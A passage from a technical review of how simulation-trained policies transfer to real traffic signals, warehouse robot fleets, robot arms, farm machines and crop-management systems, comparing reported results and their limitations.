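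Potential savings were smallest in the worst congestion. They were 2.5% on a day when a crash or similar incident closed several lanes, compared with about 17% on the best days, when the waves were lighter. In very slow traffic, a car cannot open a large enough gap to avoid the long slowdowns. A 20% saving in one simulated wave is therefore a poor guide to savings in severe traffic jams.

### One agent at each junction

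In multi-agent signal control, each junction is an agent with its own policy. It observes the traffic nearby, typically as a count of vehicles in each lane, and chooses which movements get a green light. The agents have to learn together because each one's decisions change the traffic its neighbours receive. If a green light releases 20 cars towards a junction 300 metres away, cars travelling at 10 m/s arrive about 30 seconds later, and the signal there should be ready for them.

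*Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation* (Turnau, Da and colleagues, 2025) lists sensor noise, unpredictable drivers and inaccurate traffic dynamics among the causes of the sim-to-real gap. For example, a detector that misses a third of the vehicles would report a queue of 12 as 8, and the policy might give the green to a side road with 9. The missed vehicles then wait longer, and the error can spread when the queue reaches the previous junction.

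Rules about signal phases can have a similar effect. Suppose a policy has learned to change the lights after every 10 seconds of green, in a simulator with a 3-second safety interval between greens. Some direction then has a green light 77% of the time. If the real junction requires a 6-second interval, the share falls to 62%, and the frequent changes that worked in the simulator now waste capacity. Pedestrians may also need a longer green than the policy would choose.

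Changes in demand matter most when a junction is near capacity. If one approach can handle 900 cars an hour, a demand of 850 causes short queues, but at 950 the queue grows by 50 cars every hour. Better signals may attract drivers from other streets, so the traffic that engineers recorded before installing the policy may differ from the traffic it will control.

### Grounded action transformation

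Domain randomization would vary the simulator during training so that the signal-control policy could handle such differences. Grounded action transformation instead uses recordings from the real system to correct the simulated effects of the policy's actions during training.

1. A forward model, f, learns from real recordings to predict the next traffic state, given the current state s and the policy's action a.
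2. An inverse model, h, learns from simulated data which action would produce that next state in the simulator.
3. During training, the simulator carries out the corrected action â = h(s, f(s, a)) in place of a.

For example, six cars might get through a green light in the simulator but only four on a wet road, where drivers pull away more slowly. The method searches for a simulated action that lets through closer to four cars. It can only choose among the available signal phases, so the match may be rough.

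With several junctions, the effect of an action at one junction also depends on its neighbours. One model for the whole network can account for this but becomes hard to train as the network grows, while a separate model for each junction leaves it out. Joint-local grounded action transformation keeps the separate models but gives each one the states and actions of nearby junctions. Each correction is then based on the neighbours' actions staying the same, which they do not if they are corrected at the same time. Turnau and colleagues therefore correct only some junctions at a time, either in a fixed alternating pattern or at random.

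They trained the policies in one simulator, CityFlow, and tested them in another, SUMO, which served as the "real" environment. In SUMO, they imitated rain and snow by making vehicles accelerate and brake more gently and start later. They tested in a simulator so that others could reproduce the tests and to avoid unexpected effects on real traffic. The table gives average travel times in SUMO with the random version of the joint-local method.

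| Junctions and weather | No correction | Separate models | Joint-local models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, rain | 309.9 s | 276.9 s | 263.0 s |
| 3, snow | 473.3 s | 463.4 s | 456.1 s |
| 16, rain | 485.6 s | 476.7 s | 467.1 s |
| 16, snow | 593.1 s | 573.1 s | 566.2 s |

The joint-local method gave the shortest travel times in all four cases, but most of the gap between CityFlow and SUMO remained. With three junctions in the rain, the average journey took 121 seconds in CityFlow and 310 in SUMO without correction, and the method closed about a quarter of that difference. In the other three cases, it cut travel time by only 4–5%.

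The comparison also favours the corrected policies because the researchers reported the training round that did best in SUMO for these, but chose the uncorrected policy by its results in CityFlow. The model for the whole 16-junction network scored exactly the same as no correction in all six trials, presumably because no training round improved on its starting policy. A city could not select a policy this way without first trying many versions on its streets. To train the forward model, it would also need to run an imperfect policy on live junctions or find other suitable recordings.

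None of these comparisons includes a conventional signal plan, so they do not show whether the learned signals would improve on what a city already has. A field trial could test this more easily than the highway experiment could test cruise control, because engineers can switch a whole group of junctions between two plans. They could alternate weekly between the learned policy and a recently retuned conventional plan, and also measure travel times on the surrounding streets in case the traffic has only moved there.

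## Warehouse robots and freight handling

The main lesson Geles and colleagues draw from their drone races is that training in varied multi-agent settings produces safe ways of interacting. They write that this "should transfer" to warehouse logistics. But they tested only drones, and a warehouse differs from a racetrack in ways that affect training and safety.

Amazon's Hercules robots lift up to 1,250 pounds (567 kg) of stock. At only 1 m/s, that load has about five times the kinetic energy of one of the 220-gram racing drones at top speed. Warehouse robots also need a new job whenever they finish one, whereas a racing drone always has the same task. Unlike the competing drones, warehouse robots usually have one owner, whose central computer can direct them all. Some also share the floor with people. Amazon says its Proteus robot moves heavy carts around employees in open areas.

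Stopping also has different consequences in a warehouse than in a race. A ground robot that travels at 0.5 m/s, the speed limit in the factory tests described earlier, and brakes at 1 m/s² stops within 13 cm. This makes many crashes easy to avoid, but a stopped robot blocks the robots behind it. Warehouse software therefore has to prevent blockages as well as collisions, and racing gives a policy little practice at preventing blockages.

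### Assigning jobs and finding paths

The software that runs a fleet has two main tasks. It assigns jobs to robots, and it plans paths to get all the robots to their destinations, which is called multi-agent path-finding. *Scaling Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding to More Realistic Settings* (2024) defines path-finding on a map of connected cells. At each step, a robot moves to a neighbouring cell or waits. Two robots collide if they enter the same cell or swap places. In the "lifelong" version, which is closer to real warehouse work, a robot gets a new destination each time it arrives.

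Robots can easily avoid collisions by waiting whenever the next cell is occupied, but deadlock is much harder to prevent. Suppose an aisle is four cells long and one cell wide. Robots A and C need to cross it from west to east, and B and D from east to west. Each takes the shortest path and waits if its next cell is occupied. If robots enter from both ends, they meet in the aisle and block each other indefinitely.

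| Step | West entrance | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | East entrance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | | | | | B |
| 1 | C | A | | | B | D |
| 2 | | C | A | B | D | |

After two steps, A and B face each other and cannot swap places, and C and D block their way back. Every move was sensible for the robot that made it, and nothing has collided, but the aisle is blocked. A planner that coordinated all four robots would have moved B and D aside at the start and let A and C through first. B would then have entered the aisle seven steps late.

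Planning for all the robots together takes rapidly more computation as their number grows. If each robot can move in four directions or wait, ten robots have nearly ten million possible combinations of moves at every step. Practical planners therefore search only a small part of the possibilities.

### Search planners and learned policies

A fast search method called Priority Inheritance with Backtracking (PIBT) can clear the blocked aisle. Suppose A has the highest priority and needs to enter cell 3. B inherits A's priority and has to move out of the way into cell 4. D then inherits the same priority and backs out of the aisle. All four robots move one cell east. If the chain didn't end in a free cell, the planner would go back and give A a different move.

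This works only if A keeps its priority long enough. If B has the highest priority at the next step, the whole line moves back west. Other search planners look further ahead. LNS2 starts with a plan that may contain collisions and repeatedly replans small groups of robots until the collisions are gone. LaCAM3 searches through complete arrangements of the fleet.

Learned path-finding instead gives each robot a policy that reacts to its surroundings. *PRIMAL* (2018) trained such a policy using both reinforcement learning and imitation of a central planner. On maps with few obstacles, the policy matched search planners and sometimes beat them, although each robot had only local information. It also ran on a mix of physical and simulated robots in a factory mock-up.

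*PRIMAL3* (He, Duhan and colleagues, 2026) combines learning and search more closely. Its policy trains on small grids, first with 8 robots and then with 10 to 14. In the second phase of training, the planner LaCAM3 takes over a robot when the policy's output is uncertain, and the policy learns to imitate the planner's choice. In use, robots exchange information with others whose routes overlap theirs. A modified version of PIBT then turns the proposed moves into collision-free ones, giving higher priority to robots that have gone longer without reaching their destinations.

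On 32-by-32 grids with randomly placed obstacles, all 300 robots reached their destinations in 92% of runs with PRIMAL3 and 100% with LNS2. In mazes, PRIMAL3 succeeded in 93.5% of runs with 64 robots but only about 50% with 128, where the search planners did better. But the search planners had up to 30 seconds to plan each run, and a busy warehouse may not have that long. The comparison may therefore understate the value of a policy that can react immediately.

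PRIMAL3 also depends heavily on conventional planning. In the maze test with 64 robots, replacing the modified PIBT with the standard version lowered the success rate from 93.5% to 88%. Removing LaCAM3's guidance as well lowered it to 77%. The rate fell to 48% without communication between robots and to 23.5% without precomputed route information. The comparison does not include PIBT by itself, so it is unclear how much the learned policy adds to the safety check.

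These success rates count a run as a failure if even one robot doesn't arrive, which makes large fleets look worse. If each robot fails independently with probability ε, all n robots succeed with probability

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

PRIMAL3 succeeded in 95% of runs with 10,000 simulated robots, or about one failure per 200,000 robots. The best earlier learned method succeeded in 25%, or about one failure per 7,000. A warehouse could tolerate either rate if a failed robot only delayed its own order, but could tolerate neither if it blocked a main aisle.

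He and colleagues then ran PRIMAL3 on eight physical robots. In one test the robots were alone on a 10-by-10 grid, and in the other they shared a larger grid with 92 virtual robots. Both tests succeeded, but the paper calls them a proof of concept and gives no failure rate or timings. The policy only chooses each robot's next cell, and a conventional controller does the driving, so the controller has to handle most of the physical differences between simulation and reality.

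Learning can also guide a search planner. *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation* (2026) applies this idea to planners that find paths for robots one at a time, with each new path avoiding the earlier ones. The order affects which robots have to wait. In the aisle example, planning for A and C first would make B and D wait outside.

The League of Robot Runners, a programming competition, offers a more independent comparison of planners because its organizers keep the test problems hidden. The simulated robots can move forward, turn 90 degrees or wait. In 2023, the organizers' software assigned the jobs and entrants only planned the paths. The winner, a search planner, repeatedly replanned the paths of groups of robots a limited number of steps ahead.

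The 2024 competition added job assignment. *Policy Search in Code Space for Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2026) uses five problems from that competition to test another kind of learning, in which an AI coding agent writes and revises the planner's code. The agent started with the 2023 winner, job-assignment code from the 2024 entrants, and PIBT, and could test its changes in simulation. The approach builds on search planners instead of replacing them with a neural network.

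### Order picking with robots and people

Path-finding planners often route robots to jobs that have already been assigned, but poor assignments can send too many robots to the same aisle. *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Logistics with Robotic and Human Co-Workers* (Krnjaic, Steleac and colleagues, 2022), from the University of Edinburgh and the warehouse-systems company Dematic, focuses on job assignment. In its main setting, people take items from shelves and put them on robotic vehicles, which carry the completed orders away. A picker and a vehicle have to reach the same shelf at about the same time, or one waits for the other.

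A "manager" policy assigns each worker to a zone, such as an aisle, and the worker's own policy chooses a shelf there. A conventional program then finds the shortest path to that shelf. The manager and the workers train together, with small rewards for picking and delivering items and a penalty for each time step.

The researchers compared these policies with two rules that Dematic uses. Under "Follow Me", each picker leads a group of vehicles around the warehouse. Under "Pick, Don't Move", each picker stays in one zone and the vehicles come to them. In a separate set of simulations, robots lifted containers onto the vehicles, which carried the containers to people at fixed stations. For these simulations, the researchers used their own rule for comparison, which gives each job to the nearest vehicle.

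The table compares the best rule with the best learned method by the number of order lines picked per hour. An order line can include several units of the same item.

| Simulated warehouse | Best rule | Best learned method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pickers, 2 aisles | 901 | 1,053 | 17% |
| Human pickers, 10 aisles | 1,098 | 1,242 | 13% |
| Human pickers, 22 aisles | 1,230 | 1,371 | 11% |
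| Human pickers, two linked buildings | 677 | 804 | 19% |
| Robot pickers, small | 52.7 | 66.7 | 27% |
| Robot pickers, large | 67.1 | 86.0 | 28% |

The manager mattered most in the larger warehouses. In the smallest one with human pickers, the best method had no manager. In the large warehouse with robot pickers, workers of the same type that shared one policy often got in each other's way. Adding a manager to spread them out raised the rate from 72 to 85.

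These are substantial gains over the rules used in industry, but they come from the last 50 episodes of training, in the same simulated warehouses where the policies learned. The pickers, who represented humans, were also simulated agents with learned policies. A simulated picker goes straight to the shelf its policy chooses, while a real one might finish another task first or help a colleague. The results have the same weakness as self-play scores because all the workers trained together. Krnjaic and colleagues could test whether the gains hold by replacing the simulated pickers with models of people who sometimes arrive late or ignore an instruction.

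*MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) moved trained delivery agents from a simple warehouse simulator to a 3D warehouse that was also simulated, where they delivered packages successfully. The paper also found that default training settings failed on warehouse tasks with infrequent rewards, and that larger tasks remained difficult.

### Learning from Amazon's operating data

*DeepFleet* (2025) presents four neural networks that predict where Amazon's warehouse robots will go and what they will do next. The networks learned from the recorded movements of hundreds of thousands of robots rather than through reinforcement learning in a simulator, so the paper provides no evidence about whether skills from simulated multi-agent training transfer.

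The researchers tested the networks on seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that they had left out of training. They compared each network's predictions for the next 60 seconds with what the robots actually did. The best network overall uses data on each robot's immediate surroundings and was trained on about 5 million robot-hours. Even after the researchers adjusted for differences in timing, its predicted paths differed from the real ones by 8.7 metres on average, which is too imprecise for avoiding collisions a minute ahead.

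The network was much better at forecasting congestion, with a relative error of 3.4% in the share of time that robots lose to delays. If robots actually lose 20% of their time, the forecast would be off by about 0.7 percentage points. This could help a planner send robots around a busy area before it fills up. But rerouting would change the traffic, and a test on recordings cannot measure that effect.

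Amazon's announcement says that DeepFleet will cut robot travel time by 10%, a figure that Digital Commerce 360 (2025) described as an estimate. The announcement gives no baseline, number of sites or method of measurement, and Amazon has not provided the evidence needed to check the figure. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes DeepFleet as already "coordinating thousands of drive units", but the DeepFleet paper, which appeared the month after the Digital Commerce 360 report, says that Amazon was still developing applications for its warehouses. DeepFleet may now be in routine operation.

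### Robot arms that share a workspace

Robot arms that share a small workspace have a similar coordination problem. Engineers may spend hundreds or thousands of hours designing their movements by hand. In *RoboBallet*, Lai, Go and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a neural network to decide which arm does which task, in what order and by what path. The network trained in simulated workspaces with four or eight arms, up to 40 tasks and 30 randomly placed obstacles. Each task only required an arm to reach a given position, without picking anything up.

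The network represents robot arms, tasks and obstacles as points in a graph and connects those that may affect one another, so it can reuse what it has learned about one pair of arms for every other pair. With eight arms and 40 tasks, it plans each tenth of a second of movement in about 0.3 milliseconds on a graphics card.

Doubling the number of arms from four to eight cut the average time for 20 tasks from about 7.5 seconds to 4.5. (The paper's figure for this reduction is 60%, but it is 40%.) A separate program that used the network to find better positions for the arms shortened the work by up to 33%. On simplified problems, the network's movements took about as long as those from a conventional planner that tried every order of tasks. However, the conventional planner could ignore collisions between arms but had to reach each target exactly, while the network only had to get within 2.5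 cm.

Lai and colleagues also ran RoboBallet's plans for four arms on real machines. They generated each plan in a simulator, smoothed it, and then had the arms carry it out, so the network did not control the arms as they moved. Engineers can check such a plan for collisions beforehand, but it cannot adapt if someone moves an object. A single network plans the movements of all the arms, so RoboBallet is evidence that centrally planned movements transfer to real machines, but not that training among other agents helps.

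### Where a warehouse narrows the gap and where it reopens

A warehouse can reduce all three sources of the sim-to-real gap. Its flat, mapped floor makes movement easier to simulate, and fixed markers or known walls help robots work out where they are. The biggest advantage is in simulating other agents, because if every robot runs the same software, the operator can run that exact software in the simulator.

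Workers remove much of this advantage, because the operator cannot copy their behaviour into the simulator. Dropped goods also make the map wrong. In the earlier example, a box in cell 3 would block the aisle, and robots would keep entering until one detected the box and the planner rerouted the others. Communication faults have a similar effect if robots stop when they lose contact. In a fleet of 1,000 robots that each lose contact once every 1,000 hours, one robot stops every hour on average.

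Timing can cause problems even when nothing has broken. In the factory study, Abdalwhab and colleagues varied how often the policy updated its commands. In simulation, more frequent updates generally helped, up to the maximum of 120 per second. On the two real robots, performance fell sharply at that rate, and one robot lightly touched a box. The laser scanners supplied only about 34 readings a second, so the policy acted on the same reading three or four times. The real system also had communication and control delays that the simulator left out. The researchers ran each rate only once in each layout, so the tests cannot establish the best rate, but they show that a setting chosen in simulation may work poorly on real robots.

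Path-finding on a grid usually assumes that all robots finish a move at the same time, as the craft robots' training simulator does. A controller can deal with late robots by keeping the planned order in which robots pass through each cell. If robot B is due to follow robot A through a junction, B waits until A has left, however long that takes. This prevents a collision but passes A's delay on to B and to every robot behind B.

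### From laboratories to ports and yards

The studies have reached very different stages, and the most commercially prominent system, DeepFleet, is the one that did not learn in a simulator.

| System | Learned from | Highest grade with reported results |
|---|---|---|
| PRIMAL and PRIMAL3 | Simulation, with examples from a search planner | Laboratory hardware |
| Dematic and Edinburgh's order picking | Simulation | Simulation |
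| *MARL Warehouse Robots* | Simulation | Simulation |
| Coding agent for the League of Robot Runners | Simulation and existing planners | Simulation |
| Factory robots | Simulation | Laboratory hardware |
| RoboBallet | Simulation | Laboratory hardware |
| DeepFleet | Operating data | Simulation (predictions compared with recordings) |

None of these studies reports a field trial in an active warehouse, and none took place in a port, freight yard or vehicle depot. *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (2026) offers a more realistic testbed for fleets of automated guided vehicles, which some ports also use, but it does not report a trial at a working site.

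Ports and yards share some of a warehouse's advantages, such as mapped ground and central dispatch. But they are outdoors, so rain affects grip and sensors. Trucks from other companies come and go, with drivers the operator does not control. Vehicles carrying heavy freight also need much more distance to stop. A vehicle that carries a container at 5 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² needs 12.5 metres, a hundred times the factory robot's stopping distance.

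## Farm machines and crop management

A farm is harder to simulate than a warehouse because the ground changes with the weather and the plants grow. Nobody can reproduce these changes in a simulator as exactly as a warehouse operator can copy its robots' software. But many farm machines work far from other machines and people, so other agents' behaviour often matters less than it does on a road.

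Researchers have used simulation to train three kinds of farm system, and the main cause of the sim-to-real gap differs for each. For a single machine moving through a field, the main cause is the ground and the plants. *Robotics in Precision Agriculture* (2026), a review of field robots, lists wheel slip, sinking and vibration, along with plants that bend, hide one another and change with the season. Fleets that divide a field also depend on wind, batteries and radio contact. Policies that decide when to water or fertilize rely on a crop model, whose errors may not show until harvest.

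The review also separates open-field tests in a single season from those that cover several seasons or sites. A policy that works in one field in June may fail in the next field, or in the same field in August.

### Steering between crop rows

Small robots that drive beneath tall maize cannot rely on satellite positioning because the leaves disturb the signal. In *LeCropFollow*, Tommaselli, Affonso and colleagues (2026) trained a single-agent policy in simulation to steer these robots by camera. The simulated plants were plain cylinders, mostly green with some red and blue, in rows 75 cm apart. An existing image network, which the researchers left unchanged, converts each camera image into maps of where the left row, the right row and their vanishing point probably lie.

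Earlier methods reduce each map to its most likely point. This policy receives the whole map, so it can respond differently when the map is blurred and the rows are hard to make out. A learned model predicts the outcomes of many possible sequences of steering commands. The robot takes a weighted average of the best sequences, carries out the first step, and then plans again.

The robot drove in a real maize field without further training. Over 12 runs along rows 74.6 metres long, it averaged 5.1 collisions per run, compared with 5.3 for an earlier camera method and 6.5 for a laser-based one. Both alternatives had been tuned for the site, so it transferred well for a policy trained among cylinders. But the robot still collided about every 15 metres, and each time someone had to put it back in the middle of the row. At that rate, it would collide about 900 times in a hectare with rows 75 cm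 apart, which has 13.3 km of rows.

The policy's advantage was much clearer where the left-hand row was badly degraded for 8.7 metres. It completed 14 of 15 runs there without a collision, compared with 8 for the laser method and 1 for the earlier camera method. When Tommaselli and colleagues ran the policy without the planning step, it did worse than any other version or method, so the planning explains most of the gain.

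Uneven ground and fallen stalks still knocked the robot off course, and better use of the camera images did little to prevent this. The field tests also covered only straight rows. *FlowRow* (2026) introduces a single-agent simulated benchmark with curved rows, missing plants, weeds of different heights and turns at the end of the row. The benchmark could reveal some failures before a field trial, but not those caused by mud.

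### Finding weeds from the air

Van Essen, van Henten and Kootstra (2025), in *A drone that learns to efficiently find non-uniformly distributed objects*, measured how much each simulated component contributed to the gap between simulation and reality by replacing one component after another with real data. Their single-agent policy guides a drone towards patches of weeds so that it doesn't have to fly over the whole field. The policy starts with a rough map from a high-altitude flight and decides after each image where to go next or whether to land.

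| Real data used in the test | Average flight steps | Weeds found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 239 | 85% |
| Weed positions | 251 | 81% |
| Weed positions and rough map | 369 | 83% |
| Weed positions, rough map and camera images | 375 | 77% |

In the last of these tests, a drone that covered the whole field needed 605 steps and found 98% of the weeds. When the real map replaced the simulated one, the share of weeds found changed little but the flights became almost 50% longer, so comparing only detection rates would not show this part of the gap.

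These tests used previously collected aerial images. In two live flights, the drone found 73% and 23% of the weeds before the researchers stopped it for repeating the same movements without progress. The rough map from the live high-altitude flight showed only 5% of the weeds in the first trial and none in the second. Much of the drop in performance also appeared when the researchers gave these maps to the policy in the offline test, so van Essen and colleagues identify the maps as the main cause.

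The live camera images probably contributed too, since the detection software found only about 55% of the weeds in view during live flights, compared with nearly all of them offline. The live flights were about a quarter as long as the offline ones, which makes the final totals hard to compare. The weeds were plastic plants set out on grass. Plastic plants are easier to count and reuse than real weeds, but they don't grow or wilt.

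A hand-written rule may work as well as the learned policy. In earlier work by the same group, a rule-based planner shortened the flight by 37% and lowered the F1 score, which accounts for both missed weeds and false alarms, by only 2%. The learned policy's flights were 38% shorter on real images, but its average results imply an F1 score about 11% lower. The two planners may not have been tested on the same fields, so the comparison is rough.

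Neither the maize robot nor the weed-finding drone needed a simulator that draws realistic plants. The drone's detector was trained on 1,618 real photographs, and the simulator imitates only the detector's output, including some mistakes. This is the arrangement described earlier for cars, in which a perception module passes its output to the planner. The two field tests therefore don't show whether a detector trained on synthetic images of weeds, rows or fruit would work outdoors.

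### Heavy machines and robot arms

An earlier study of a much heavier vehicle shows what a simulator can leave out even when the motion transfers well. In *Sim-to-real transfer of active suspension control using deep reinforcement learning*, Wiberg, Wallin and colleagues (2023) worked with a six-wheeled forestry machine that weighs up to 31 tonnes when loaded and can raise or lower each wheel to stay level. Its hydraulics take 0.2 to 0.7 seconds to respond to a throttle command, so at 0.8 m/s the machine can travel 56 cm before a new command takes effect.

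The researchers tuned about 50 simulator settings by hand until the simulated machine responded like the real one. They then trained single-agent policies with different preparations. One learned in ideal conditions with no penalty for abrupt commands. The reward for the others included the term

r_smooth = −Σ mᵢ(aᵢ,ₜ − aᵢ,ₜ₋₁)²,

where aᵢ,ₜ is the command to actuator i at step t and mᵢ sets the size of the penalty. Two of these policies also trained with delays and sensor noise.

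On level gravel, each policy had to reach targets 25 metres away, one straight ahead and one to either side. The two policies trained with delays reached three and two of the three targets, and the one trained with only the smoothness penalty reached one. The policy without the penalty did best in simulation but much worse on the real machine, where it kept switching the throttle between extremes. (A positioning fault spoiled its data for the two turns.)

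In some runs, the real machine shook and its hydraulic motors made a pulsating noise. All four policies had moved the machine smoothly in the simulator. Wiberg and colleagues had not anticipated the shaking or the noise, so the reward did not penalize either. Because the sim-to-real gap measures only what the designer chose to score, a real machine can reach its target as well as the simulated one, with no measured gap, while wearing out its pumps.

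The suspension control also transferred, within limits. When the wheels on one side crossed a ramp, the policy kept the machine's tilt to about 6 degrees, compared with an estimated 14 degrees if the suspension had been locked. With the ramp on the other side, the machine got stuck on its chassis. For safety, the policy could use only half the suspension's range. Wet November weather kept the researchers from testing on natural terrain, so the results come from gravel and artificial obstacles.

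Later single-agent tests have moved from driving to handling plants. *Visuomotor Robotic Pruning in Planar Orchards Using Hybrid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports 10 trials in a laboratory and 28 in apple and cherry orchards, in weather from mild rain to bright sun. The researchers trained a separate policy for each of two tree shapes, and an operator ended a trial if an unacceptable collision seemed likely. The researchers aimed to demonstrate transfer rather than measure performance.

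Clutter remains difficult for robotic arms that pick fruit. In *Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Fruit Harvesting* (2025), a laboratory arm succeeded in half of its attempts to pick one ripe strawberry from among five unripe ones. With more unripe fruit, it did worse than in simulation. *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Path-Safe Target Reaching in Robotic Harvesting* (2026) describes a lettuce-harvesting policy that ran on a physical arm with 150 targets. The policy needed no retraining, but the researchers added a fixed correction to the arm's positions.

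### Fleets that divide a field

Joint training has a clearer purpose when several robots share a field, because each should cover what the others miss, but it also adds sources of error. Suppose a drone with an airspeed of 10 m/s flies to a point 1 km away and back. The trip takes 200 seconds in still air but 267 seconds with a 5 m/s wind along the route, because the headwind adds more time than the tailwind saves. Drones that learned to divide a field in still air may run out of battery in wind before finishing their shares. If one loses radio contact, the others receive no updates on which strips it has covered.

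*Reinforcement Learning-Based Energy-Aware Coverage Path Planning for Precision Agriculture* (2026) illustrates how much charging arrangements can matter, using a single-agent policy in simulation. With the best layout of charging stations, the robot covered 94.6% of the field. With two-thirds fewer stations, coverage fell to 82.5% and the job took about 37% longer. Even the best layout had an energy-violation rate of 11.4%, which on a real farm could leave the robot stranded until someone retrieved it.

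Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Complementary Routes for Scouting Persimmon Orchards during Shoot Growth with CoverShare*, trained six policies to inspect different parts of a simulated 6.7-hectare orchard. Part of each policy's reward depends on how much coverage the team would lose without it:

ℓᵢ = (places visited by all policies) − (places visited by all except policy i).

If two policies visit only the same ten rows, ℓ is zero for both, because removing either one would lose no rows. A third policy that visits two new rows has ℓ = 2. With 40 moves per route, the six policies together observed an average of 17.8 of the orchard's 107 scouting units, compared with 8.3 for six runs of a single policy.

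This is multi-agent training only in a limited sense, because each policy moves through its own copy of the orchard, so two robots cannot meet in a lane or block each other. The simulation also leaves out steering and turning limits. Six runs of one policy are also a weak baseline, since a conventional planner with a map of the orchard could assign each robot different rows from the start.

*EIA-SEC* (2025) is a clearer case of cooperative multi-agent training. It controls several kinds of drone over a simulated farm laid out like a real teaching farm in Zhuozhou, China. Each type of drone flies at a fixed height of 18, 20 or 22 metres. The paper compares its method only with other multi-agent learning methods, on the grounds that simpler rules cannot handle the task. It should also have tested search planners, which coordinate warehouse robots very well.

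A four-armed apple harvester is the closest thing to a real-farm test of multi-agent training. In *Multi-Arm Robot Task Planning for Fruit Harvesting Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2023) describe the upper and lower pairs of arms as two agents in a Markov game. The agents earn reward for reaching new fruit and lose it for colliding or taking too long. But one central controller receives all the information and chooses every action, and the researchers trained it with an ordinary single-agent algorithm. Like RoboBallet in the previous section, the controller coordinates several arms but did not learn alongside other learning agents.

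They tested three ways of assigning fruit to the arms in an orchard, each on a different row of trees.

| Method | Reachable apples picked | Average time per apple |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 149 of 186 (80%) | 7.0 s |
| Earlier hand-designed planner | 120 of 176 (68%) | 6.1 s |
| Learned planner | 115 of 145 (79%) | 5.8 s |

The learned planner was the fastest but did not pick a larger share of apples than random assignment. It picked more apples than the hand-designed planner, which Li and colleagues attribute to its ability to try again after a failed grasp. The hand-designed planner never revises its plan, so adding retries might close much of that gap without any learning. With all three methods, the arms could reach only about 40% of the apples, a mechanical limit that no planner can fix. As a result, the learned planner harvested 30% of the fruit on its row.

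### Learning to manage a crop in simulation

Policies for watering and fertilizing pose a different difficulty because an action may take months to affect the harvest. With daily decisions and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a yield 120 days away counts for only 30% of its value, while the cost of fertilizer counts in full on the day of use. A policy can therefore learn to apply too little fertilizer.

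Several simulators turn established crop models into environments for reinforcement learning. According to Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern (2025), in *WOFOSTGym*, gym-DSSAT focuses on watering and fertilizing maize, and CropGym on winter wheat in soil short of nitrogen. Their own WOFOSTGym covers 23 annual crops and two perennials. One example of its reward is

Rₜ = yield − C(Fₜ + Iₜ),

where Fₜ and Iₜ are the fertilizer and water applied and C sets their cost. The simulator tracks 210 features of the crop, soil and weather, but a policy usually observes only a few, as a farmer would. A version with several farms gives one policy observations from all of them, so it is still single-agent training.

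Even a carefully fitted crop model makes errors that matter to a grower. Solow and colleagues fitted theirs to between six and 15 years of records for each grape variety. Across the ten varieties they compare, the model's typical error was 4.4 days for bud opening, 3.8 for flowering and 7.4 for the start of ripening. A policy that times watering by these stages could be about a week off even in normal weather.

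Testing an irrigation policy on later years shows how it handles new weather, but does not reveal errors in the crop model. In *Deep reinforcement learning for irrigation scheduling using high-dimensional sensor feedback* (2023), a single-agent policy learned to irrigate wheat using weather from 1981–2010, then beat a conventional watering rule on weather from 2011–2020. But the same crop model calculated the harvest in both periods, so any mistake in how it represents roots or soil would affect both sets of results.

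Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AgriManager*, ran a harder test, moving single-agent policies between three crop simulators. They used a language model as the policy because it can read a description of whatever measurements and actions a farm offers. Training on one simulator usually worsened performance on another. A policy trained on a mixture of simulators and goals that excluded the tested combination achieved about 86% of a specialist's improvement in one simulator but fell short of the specialists in the other two. These tests change the available measurements and actions as well as the crop model, so they don't isolate the effect of modelling errors, but a policy that performs poorly in a second simulator seems unlikely to work in a real field.

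When they trained an ordinary neural network to manage several crops, it earned less on average than applying no water or fertilizer, even on crops it had trained with.

Some researchers split crop management between several agents. *NDRL* (2025) trains two nested agents to schedule water and nitrogen for cotton. The timing of the resulting schedule is broadly similar to records from field experiments early in the season but differs later. Nobody grew cotton with the new schedule, so the comparison shows that the schedule looks reasonable but not how much cotton it would yield.

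### Irrigation and greenhouse trials

The field evidence for learned irrigation is small. Ding and Du (2023), in *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field*, describe a single-agent policy that watered six almond trees in two raised beds for 15 days. It chooses each night how much water to give every tree, and tries to keep the water in the soil between two limits:

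V_wilt + 0.5V_avail ≤ V ≤ V_wilt + V_avail.

V_wilt is the amount of soil water at which the tree can no longer draw enough, and V_avail is the additional water the soil can hold for the tree. If these are 10 and 12 cm of water, the target range is 16 to 22 cm. The reward is negative outside that range and rises within it as the policy uses less water.

At one decision a day, training the irrigation policy on real trees would have taken 384 years, so the researchers built a soil simulator from two months of measurements and trained the policy in it with ten years of weather data. On the real trees, a safety check used the same soil model to predict the result of each decision. If the predicted result was unsafe, the system used the standard method instead, which replaces the water lost since the last irrigation. An error in the soil model could therefore cause errors in both the policy and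 its safety check.

The system used up to 9.52% less water than the standard method. Ding and Du note that growers usually add a safety margin to the standard method, which makes it overwater, so reducing that margin might save some of the same water. The trees showed no harm, but 15 days is too short to measure an effect on the almond harvest.

Weather limits what longer trials can show. A hundred plots in one summer can average out differences in soil, but they all get the same weather. A policy that did well in seven years out of ten and damaged the crop in the other three would have a 34% chance of passing three annual trials without a bad year.

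Greenhouses avoid part of this problem because growers can measure and control most of the conditions. Solow and colleagues report that reinforcement learning has worked in greenhouses but remains limited in open fields. In Wageningen University's Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, competing teams use software to run real greenhouse compartments while a crop grows. Each team controls its own compartment, so its software does not have to learn among other agents.

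### Why opponents help less against weather and soil

The search for this report found no farm system in routine operation that could be traced to simulated multi-agent training, and no outdoor test of separate robots that had learned to cover or spray a field together. The search consisted of five queries on a preprint server and one on the web, all about multi-robot farming, and several of the results went unread. It left out manufacturers' websites and farm news, so it could easily have missed a commercial system.

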